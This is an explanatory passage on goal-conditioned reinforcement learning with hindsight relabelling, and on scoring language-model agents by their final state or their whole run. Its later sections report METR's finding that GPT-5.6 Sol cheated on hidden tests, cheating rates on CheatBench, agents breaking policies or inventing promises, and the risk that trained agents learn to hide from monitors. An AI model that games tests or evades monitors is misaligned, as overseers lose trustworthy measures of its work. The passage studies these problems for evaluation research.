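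Here g is the goal, s′ is the state after the action, the double bars denote distance, and ε is the tolerance. If the goal is 4 metres along a track and the tolerance is 5 centimetres, arriving at 3.97 metres gives a reward of 0 and arriving at 3.90 metres gives −1.

In 2015, Schaul and colleagues introduced universal value function approximators, which take the goal as an input alongside the state. One neural network can then estimate q(s, a, g) for every goal, and what it learns about cell 3 may improve its estimates for cell 4. They showed that such a network can produce good actions for combinations of state and goal that were not in its training data.

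The network still has to receive a reward other than −1 from time to time. Andrychowicz and colleagues designed a test environment in which the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a randomly chosen row. A row of forty bits has about a trillion possible states. A limit that grows with the cube of the number of states is useless at this size, and they argue that better exploration methods don't help either, because there are too many states to visit.

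### Learning from a run that missed

Their solution, hindsight experience replay, treats a failed run as a successful run for a different goal. Suppose the robot starts in cell 2, is supposed to reach cell 4, and goes 2-3-2-1 before the episode ends. It didn't reach cell 4, but it did reach cell 1. The learner stores the run once with the original goal and once with cell 1 as the goal, and it recomputes the rewards:

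| Step | Move | Reward for goal "cell 4" | Reward for goal "cell 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 3 to 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | −1 | 0 |

The relabelled run begins with a detour on its way to cell 1. Q-learning doesn't copy the detour, because it learns from each step separately. In step 3, moving left from cell 2 reaches cell 1 immediately, so that move gets a value of 0, whereas moving right has a true value of −2.

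Relabelling puts several demands on the task and the learner:

- The learner must be able to compute the reward for any goal, and to find a goal that a given state achieves.
- The goal may affect which actions the agent chooses but not what those actions do.
- The learning method has to be off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. The robot moved left in step 3 while trying to reach cell 4, and the learner uses that move to improve the policy for cell 1.

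A standard deep Q-learning method solved the bit-flipping task for up to 13 bits, or 8,192 states. When Andrychowicz and colleagues added relabelling, the method easily solved the task for up to 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ states. With relabelling, at least half of the runs it replayed contained a reward other than −1.

Relabelling was also crucial when a robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck, or lift a box to a point in the air. The trained policies also worked on a physical arm. With relabelling, the plain reward of 0 or −1 did better than shaped rewards that gave the agent more guidance.

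The lifting result, however, depended on starting half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) repeats the three tasks with a tolerance of 5 centimetres and without these starts, and relabelling alone always failed at lifting. This would be expected if a random gripper almost never lifts a box, because runs without a lift only achieve goals on the table. Andrychowicz and colleagues later found that they could drop the special starts by placing some of the lifting targets on the table.

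### How relabelling distorts the evidence

Lanka and Wu (2018) object in *ARCHER* that relabelling assumes the policy would have chosen the same actions if it had received the new goal from the start. In the example, a robot sent to cell 1 would probably not have begun by moving right. They conclude that relabelled runs overstate the probability of their actions, and compensate by making relabelled rewards higher than real ones. With a step penalty, a relabelled step might give a reward of −0.5 instead of −1. This sped up learning on two simulated tasks, in which an arm reaches for a target or flicks a spinner.

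The explanation is less convincing than the result. Q-learning's update for a step uses what followed the action, which doesn't depend on how likely the policy was to choose that action. In a deterministic environment, the mismatch that Lanka and Wu describe therefore doesn't make the recorded outcome wrong. Faster learning on two tasks also doesn't show that the mismatch was the cause.

Chance creates a clearer bias, because the learner chooses the new goal after seeing the outcome. Suppose a push sends a puck to a near zone 90 per cent of the time and to a far zone 10 per cent of the time. A robot aims for the far zone 100 times with this push and succeeds 10 times. If the learner also stores a copy of each attempt, with the zone where the puck stopped as the goal, it has 110 attempts at the far zone with 20 successes, a rate of 18 per cent. All 90 of its attempts at the near zone are successes.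 If the robot had been aiming somewhere else, every stored attempt at the far zone would be a success. Smaller penalties on relabelled steps would add to this overestimate.

### Relabelling a goal that depends on the history

Fetching and delivering need more care, because the robot's last position doesn't show which deliveries it has made. Suppose the robot should deliver the parcel to cell 4, and the episode ends after the run 2-1-0-1-2-3. The next table shows the verdict minus 1 after each action, for the original goal and two possible replacements. It uses the lasting verdict for deliveries and the momentary one for being in a cell.

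| Goal | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to cell 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Be in cell 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Deliver to cell 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot enters cell 1 on steps 1 and 3, but only step 3 completes a delivery. A learner that stores isolated moves and relabels them by position would reward both steps. It would also count the run 2-3-2-1 as a delivery to cell 1, although the robot never touched the parcel.

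The learner therefore has to apply the new goal function to the whole run before splitting it into steps. If it stores an automaton state with each step, it must run the new goal's automaton from the start of the episode and store those states with the relabelled steps. It can't rely on the old states because each goal has its own automaton. After step 3, for example, the automaton for cell 4 is in "parcel held" and the automaton for cell 1 is in "delivered".

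### Distance or probability of arrival

Yang and Pajarinen distinguish two ways to interpret a goal-conditioned value, as a distance or as a probability. Each interpretation has led to its own learning methods.

For the distance reading, a quasimetric network builds the triangle inequality into its output, so that no training can violate it. One simple design computes several numbers fᵢ for each state and sets

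d(x, y) = maxᵢ max(0, fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x)).

The change in each fᵢ from x to z is the sum of its changes from x to y and from y to z, so d(x, z) can't exceed d(x, y) + d(y, z). But d(x, y) can differ from d(y, x).

Quasimetric reinforcement learning, which Tongzhou Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains a network to place states as far apart as possible while keeping the distance across every observed step at 1 or less. Suppose the data contain steps from cell 2 to cell 3 and from cell 3 to cell 4. The triangle inequality then limits the distance from cell 2 to cell 4 to 2, and training raises it to exactly 2 if no shorter route exists. The network learns this distance without seeing a run from cell 2 to cell 4. Chance is a problem for this method too, because a single lucky step can make two states look close.

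On the probability reading, the value measures how much of its discounted future the robot spends at the goal. Nakamura, Yamanokuchi and colleagues (2026), in *ViSA*, define it as

Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = g | s, a),

where the sum runs over all t from 0 and sₜ is the state t steps later. With γ = 0.9, a robot that is certain to reach cell 4 in two steps and stay there has a value of 0.9² = 0.81. If it leaves at once and never returns, the value is only 0.081.

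Contrastive reinforcement learning estimates this quantity without computing rewards. One network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers, another does the same for a possible goal, and the dot product of the two lists is the score. For each stored step, the learner picks a state from later in the same run as a positive example and states from other runs as negative examples. With γ = 0.9, it picks the next state 10 per cent of the time, the one after that 9 per cent, and so on, so the average gap is 10 steps. Training raises the score of the positive example relative to the negative examples.

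After perfect training, the score is the natural logarithm of how much more likely the goal is after this step than in the data as a whole, plus a term that doesn't depend on the goal. If the goal is eight times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.1. Nakamura and colleagues choose actions using the score in place of the value. This requires the extra term to be the same for all actions in a state, which their training formula alone doesn't ensure.

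Contrastive learning gives poor estimates for goals the agent rarely visits, because those states seldom appear as positive examples. Nakamura and colleagues add examples from later in the same run and report more accurate values for hard-to-reach goals on simulated and real robots.

### Learning from stored runs alone

In recent work, the agent often learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded runs, without trying anything itself. This suits robots whose mistakes are expensive, but the agent has to combine pieces of different runs. If one run goes from cell 2 to cell 3 and another from cell 3 to cell 4, but neither covers the whole trip, relabelling each run with its own later states never pairs the first move with cell 4 as the goal.

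Pairing moves with goals from anywhere in the data solves this, but it also creates pairs in which the goal can't be reached, such as a robot at the bottom of the stairs and a goal at the door. Offline methods usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so the agent may imitate actions unrelated to the goal. Yang and Pajarinen train a classifier to estimate which goals are reachable and select those pairs more often. The classifier learns from states later in the same run, which are known to be reachable, and from randomly paired goals, which may or may not be. Across six simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand, this improved performance significantly, by nearly 50 per cent in one case.

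Long episodes are also difficult because reaching the goal at the end barely changes the value at the start. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (Zhang, 2026) compares two behaviours that both earn −1 at each step until the last, when one reaches the goal and the other doesn't. Their values at the start differ by γ raised to the number of remaining steps. With γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, the difference is about 0.007, which a small error in the network can hide. If the failing behaviour kept collecting penalties forever, the difference would be 100 times as large, about 0.66, but still small compared with values close to −100.

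Zhang's method replaces some of the −1 penalties with 0 during training. It first trains a separate value function to estimate progress towards the goal. Then it compares the estimate for each state with the estimate for the state 25 steps later in the same run. If the estimate has risen by more than a threshold, the current step earns 0. Without discounting, the robot would have to get more than 15 steps closer to the goal in those 25 steps to pass the threshold. A step that earns 0 this way doesn't end the run, and the learner still adds the estimated value of the next state.

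Unlike potential-based shaping, this can change which policy is optimal, as Zhang acknowledges. Suppose a recorded run takes 80 steps to reach a goal that is 60 steps away, making steady progress throughout. All but about the last 25 steps could then earn 0, as could all but about the last 25 steps of the direct 60-step run, so the training reward no longer reflects the difference in length. But no reward is above 0, so the agent can't gain from going in circles.

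Zhang used two maze tasks and a kitchen task to test whether it matters which steps have their penalty removed. With the rewards unchanged, the average score was 38.8. Removing the penalty from randomly chosen steps, as often on average as the full method does, also gave 38.8. Removing it from every step with a recorded state 25 steps later gave 41.9, and the full method gave 72.6. The gain therefore depends on identifying progress, not just on removing penalties.

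OGBench, a benchmark for offline goal-conditioned learning, includes mazes for a simulated four-legged robot and tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes and other objects. Zhang reports scores for 18 OGBench tasks, nine with state measurements as input and nine with camera images. The table averages the scores within each group.

| Method | Measurements | Images | All 18 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasimetric learning | 27.9 | 6.3 | 17.1 |
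| Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning | 33.3 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Contrastive learning | 33.8 | 38.8 | 36.3 |
| HIQL | 47.2 | 49.3 | 48.3 |
| Zhang's method | 60.0 | 43.7 | 51.9 |

Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating actions that don't appear in the data, and Zhang's method is the same algorithm with altered rewards. HIQL adds a high-level policy that chooses intermediate goals for a low-level policy to reach. HIQL scores higher than Zhang's method on 11 of the 18 tasks, including seven of the nine with images, where Zhang expects progress to be harder to estimate. Zhang's method has the higher overall average, mostly because of its scores on the three object tasks with measurements. The scores for the other methods come from the benchmark's published reference results, so the methods weren't all tested under the same experimental set-up.

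Scores also vary with the maze and the data. On large mazes with long runs, contrastive learning scores 83 and HIQL 91. When the data consist of short runs that the agent has to combine, contrastive learning falls to 11 and HIQL to 67. Contrastive learning's drop is consistent with how it picks positive examples, which always come from the same run. Quasimetric learning scores 75 on the same large maze with long runs but 0 on the giant one. On the giant maze with short runs and camera images, every method in Zhang's comparison scores 0.

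### Goals written as facts

A goal can also be a set of facts, such as "block A is on block B" and "block B is on block C". The agent achieves it when all the facts hold. Ståhlberg and Geffner use such goals to train policies on small planning problems and test them on much larger ones. For example, they trained policies for stacking blocks on problems with at most 14 blocks and tested them on problems with 20 to 50.

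If an agent is supposed to build a tower of four blocks and gets only two in place, the learner can relabel the run with a new goal in several ways. It can use the complete final state, including irrelevant facts about other blocks. It can keep only the facts from the original goal that hold at the end. Or it can replace the named blocks with variables, so that any tower of the same shape counts.

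| New goal | Test problems solved, out of 1,500 |
|---|---|
| The complete final state | 765 (51.0%) |
| The original facts that hold at the end | 1,236 (82.4%) |
| The same pattern with any objects | 1,179 (78.6%) |

LAMA, a standard planning program, solved 1,212 of the problems, or 80.8 per cent. The figures for the learned policies are somewhat favourable because Ståhlberg and Geffner trained ten models for each type of problem and chose the best one using validation problems.

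Keeping original facts works only if the agent sometimes achieves part of the goal. In a maze, the goal is a single fact about the agent's location, so the agent can't achieve part of it. After 120 hours of training across ten runs, this method had yielded no episodes to relabel. Replacing the location with a variable solved the problem because every episode ends at some location, and the resulting policy reached every goal in the test.

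One of the failures was on a task much like the running example. A truck that can carry only one package at a time has to bring several packages to the same place. Random driving occasionally delivers one package but hardly ever two, so the learned policies usually delivered one and stopped. The two better methods solved only 11 and 12 of 100 test problems.

Dead ends cause a different failure. In one domain, an agent makes sandwiches for children, some of whom can't eat gluten. If it uses up the gluten-free ingredients too early, it can feed only some of the children. Relabelling turns that run into a success for the smaller goal of feeding those children, so the learner gets no example of why the original goal failed. A parcel robot that falls down the stairs would also achieve the goal "be at the bottom of the stairs". The relabelled run could teach it how to get there, but not to avoid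 ending up there when it has a parcel to deliver.

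## Judging language-model agents by the final state or by the whole run

A language model that uses tools works in steps, like the parcel robot. At each step it writes a message to a user or calls a tool, for example to query a database, and receives a reply or a result. Its context, the text it works from, normally includes all earlier messages, calls and results unless the run is too long to fit. The context is close to a full history, so the model's policy has the memory that the robot needed an automaton to provide.

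A designer can score a run by applying a goal function to the whole history or by checking only whether the final state is in a goal set. Suppose a shop requires its agent to get a customer's consent before issuing a refund. A check on the final account balance gives the same result whether or not the agent asked, even though the agent can tell the two histories apart.

### A database and a set of tests

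Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, test customer-service agents in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. A second language model plays the customer. The agent receives a policy document and can read and change a database through its tools. When the customer ends the conversation, the agent's reward is

r = r_action × r_output.

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the intended one, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can't do both, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know how much each would save. The agent succeeds if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64". It can look up any number of records, because reading doesn't change the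 database.

The second factor searches the conversation, so the reward isn't strictly a function of the final database. But the result doesn't depend on when or why the agent mentioned a number, so if we count the agent's messages as part of the final state, the reward defines a goal set.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can earn a reward of 1 and still break the policy, for example if the agent issues the return without the customer's explicit confirmation. The reward also stays the same if the agent invents a shop rule or takes 20 turns on a task that needs three. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) explains that τ-bench supports extra checks on actions and messages, but that the main reward omits them in most tasks.

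Coding tasks often use hidden tests instead. The agent edits a program, and the grader then runs tests that the agent hasn't seen. If f stands for the final files and each test Tᵢ returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the verdict is

g = T₁(f) × T₂(f) × … × Tₙ(f).

Every factor depends only on f, so the verdict is the same even if the agent copied its solution from a forbidden source, or changed files it was supposed to leave alone and later restored them. Tests also cover only some inputs. A program that should sort any list can pass ten tests by returning ten stored answers, which is why designers hide the tests. If an agent knows the tests, passing them is much weaker evidence that its program works.

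### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Length here means the time a human expert needs, not how long the agent can run.

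METR gives an agent over a hundred software tasks of different lengths and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of the time each task takes a human. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than a tenfold rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

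METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task disallows. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. The horizon depends heavily on how METR treats these runs:

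| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The highest is far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks.

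One set of runs can give three different horizons, depending on how cheating is scored. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves four within the rules, passes two by cheating and fails four. Its success rate is 4/10 if cheating counts as failure, 4/8 if METR discards the two cheating runs and 6/10 if cheating counts as success. Judging by these tasks alone, the agent's horizon would be below 16 hours in the first case, exactly 16 hours in the second and above 16 hours in the third.

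Discarding the runs in which an agent cheated favours an agent that cheats when it is stuck. An agent that solves half its tasks honestly and cheats on the rest would have a success rate of 100 per cent on the remaining runs. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which helps to explain why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

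Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks within the rules if it had tried. The figure of 11.3 hours covers only what it achieved by permitted means. To find out whether it could do better, METR would need new runs in which the shortcuts weren't available.

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons in METR's original chart doubled every four months, so a factor of 24 corresponds to about a year and a half of progress at that rate. Other sources of error are smaller. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) estimates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would change a horizon by a factor of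 2.3 in either direction.

Cheating rates also differ between models, ranging from 11 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 per cent for Grok on the benchmark CheatBench, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. A ranking that counted cheating as success could therefore favour the models that cheat most.

METR based its overall judgement on other evidence, namely benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

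### Reading the whole run

Under METR's standard method, a run succeeds if it passes the final check and contains no detected cheating. This is an avoidance goal, like reaching cell 4 without entering cell 0 first. One extra bit of memory can record whether a violation has occurred. Detecting the violation is harder, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes automated monitors that try to do so. If the monitors miss cheating in a run that passes the final check, the run counts as a success and raises METR's time-horizon estimate.

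Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, used a language model to look for violations in τ-bench runs. They gave GPT-5 the policy, the intended result and the full transcript. The six questions that counted towards the score were whether the agent:

- acted within the policy;
- described the policy correctly;
- did what it claimed to have done;
- reported data accurately;
- respected the customer's wishes;
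- answered the customer's questions.

Each answer is 1 or 0, and the new score is the original success verdict multiplied by all six answers, so one violation reduces the score to 0. The table gives average scores over four attempts at each task.

| Agent | Shop, final state | Shop, whole run | Airline, final state | Airline, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
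| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Between 27 and 78 per cent of the runs originally counted as successes contained a violation, depending on the agent and the setting. In the shop setting, Mistral ranks above Kimi when agents are judged by the final state, but below it when they are judged by the whole run.

Cao and colleagues checked 150 of the judge's assessments by hand and confirmed 134, an error rate of about 11 per cent. They also read all 131 airline runs that passed the original check but that the judge flagged, and confirmed about 95 per cent of the flags. For GPT-5, two of the 32 flagged runs were false alarms. Removing them lowers the share of flawed successes from about 27 to 25 per cent, so false alarms explain little of the gap.

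Neither check shows how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent. If it were lenient towards its own runs, the results would look much the same, and rereading only the flagged runs wouldn't reveal the leniency.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats all violations as equally serious. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) shows how much this can matter by examining runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Of 723 violations, 449 broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. These occurred in 128 of 140 runs by Claude, so a strict score would fail 91 per cent of those runs for something that need not affect the customer. Another rule required a calculator for all arithmetic, and in one example the agent broke it by correctly adding 248 and 259 without one.

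### A judge tested on known faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures missed faults as well as false alarms, using a simulated refund desk where the correct verdict on every run is known. A fixed script handled 100 requests correctly. Another 300 runs each contained one inserted fault, such as a skipped eligibility check, a refund of the wrong amount or an invented promise in the reply. In 175 of these 300 runs, the customer still got the right refund or the case went to a human as it should.

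The first row of the next table follows from how Mohammadi built the runs, because checking the outcome catches exactly the other 125. The remaining rows are test results. The judges were language models with 14 billion and 8 billion parameters.

| Grader | Faulty runs flagged, out of 300 | Correct runs flagged, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the final outcome | 125 | 0 |
| Eight written rules | 200 | 0 |
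| 14B judge, reads request and reply | 184 | 33 |
| 14B judge, checks every step | 257 | 0 |
| 8B judge, checks every step | 297 | 100 |

A detection rate means little on its own. The 8B judge, for example, flagged every correct run too. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the 14B judge that read only the request and the reply saw the same text as in the correct versions and couldn't have detected these faults. It still flagged 34 to 76 per cent of these runs, depending on the type, and it flagged the correct versions equally often.

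The 14B judge that checked every step caught all 200 of these faults. It missed 41 of 50 invented promises in the replies and two runs that stopped too early. A check on the outcome would catch both of those runs, so the two checks together would flag 259 runs and miss only the 41 with invented promises.

The true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent even with no false alarms in 100 runs. At that rate, if 5 per cent of real runs were faulty, only about 55 per cent of flagged runs would be faulty. The inserted faults also differ from the mistakes real agents make, so the error rates may not apply to real runs.

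### Penalties for calls and turns

A score for the whole run can also count its steps, some of which may be wasted. *CARE-PO* (2026) analyses 221 runs by two language models on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for general assistants, and finds that 68 per cent of tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer.

A plain penalty of −1 per call would be risky, because a language-model agent can usually end the run by giving an answer. As with the robot on the stairs, early termination would then spare it further penalties. *RetroAgent* (2026) avoids this in training an agent to plan the synthesis of molecules. If the agent finds a complete route after N calls to a chemistry model, its reward is 1 minus

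min(0.3, 0.02 × max(0, N − 20)),

with further deductions for long routes and faulty calls. The first 20 calls are free, 30 calls cost 0.2, and the penalty stops growing at 35. If the agent makes valid calls but finds no complete route, it gets −1 however many calls it made, so it saves nothing by giving up early.

*Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025) tests how strong such a penalty should be. It trains a model to answer questions with a search tool and varies the weight of the penalty on the number of searches. Accuracy was highest and most consistent with a weight of 0.1, and the agent learned early in training to make fewer unnecessary searches. Accuracy fell when the weight was 0.3.

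A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, each search subtracts the stated weight, and a second search would raise the chance of a correct answer from 0.6 to 0.75. The second search adds 0.15 to the expected reward before the penalty, so the agent should make it if the penalty is 0.1 but not if it is 0.3. This doesn't explain why a small penalty improved accuracy. A penalty can't raise the best accuracy the agent could reach, so the gain must come from training, which was also more stable with the small penalty.

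*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that a strong penalty early in training may teach an agent to avoid tools altogether. In the corridor of 20 cells, the step penalty instead pushed the agent to try new actions. The effects differ because the agent in the corridor could escape the penalty only by reaching the goal, while a language model can escape it by answering at once.

Designers can also use such penalties only to compare finished runs. In *RideWay* (2026), a run must first pass a test for success. Its score is then

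λ_tool^(excess tool calls) × λ_turn^(excess turns),

which has the same form as the discounted success reward, with separate discount factors for calls and turns. *RideWay* estimates the two factors from people's choices between pairs of successful runs, so they reflect how much each kind of delay bothers a user.

### Cost, reproducibility and gaming

The main argument for final-state checks is that they are fast and always give the same verdict on the same result. Yao and colleagues chose one for these reasons, though it required slow, careful work on the tasks because each must have only one correct final database. To find ambiguous tasks, they ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with low success rates.

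A reproducible verdict can still be wrong. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks that left out legitimate ways to help the customer, so an agent could fail for a reasonable choice. They also found accidental successes, in which the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out an action. Some work has no final state that a program can check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff had to score the results themselves, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the results useful.

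Model judges are less reproducible. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge with the same prompt on newer software, it flagged 20 to 26 per cent of the faults that left the reply unchanged, down from 34 to 76 per cent. Model judges also cost more, because a model has to read every run. At the refund desk, taking a majority vote of three verdicts tripled the number of readings without a measurable gain.

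Neither objection rules out scoring the whole run, because written rules can handle some of the scoring. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes ToolSandbox, a benchmark that checks for intermediate milestones and forbidden events, much as a reward machine would. *GroundEval* (2026) scores an agent's recorded actions by fixed rules, without a judge model. But rules miss whatever their designer didn't anticipate, and they can be too rigid. Mohammadi's eight rules missed all 50 cases in which the agent called the wrong tool. Another rule, on the order of calls, caught all of them, but it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that had passed the original rules.

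Agents can game a score based on the final state or one based on the whole run. In the cheating that METR detected, agents tried to pass final checks by disallowed means, and METR could count this as failure only because the runs contained evidence of it. An agent that learns to satisfy a judge of the whole run may learn to leave no such evidence. METR would not be fully reassured if later models showed far fewer violations, since they might have learned to evade detection. Mantas Mazeika, who co-wrote CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to hide from monitors.

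As a precaution, a designer can base the judge's verdict on tool logs where possible, because the agent has less control over them than over its own messages. The designer can also keep the judge out of training. METR praises OpenAI for not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training would reward the model for concealing its intentions there. The same argument applies to a judge. If the designer trains with final-state checks and written rules and uses the judge only for evaluation, the judge's verdicts stay more informative, but training doesn't discourage violations that only the judge can detect.
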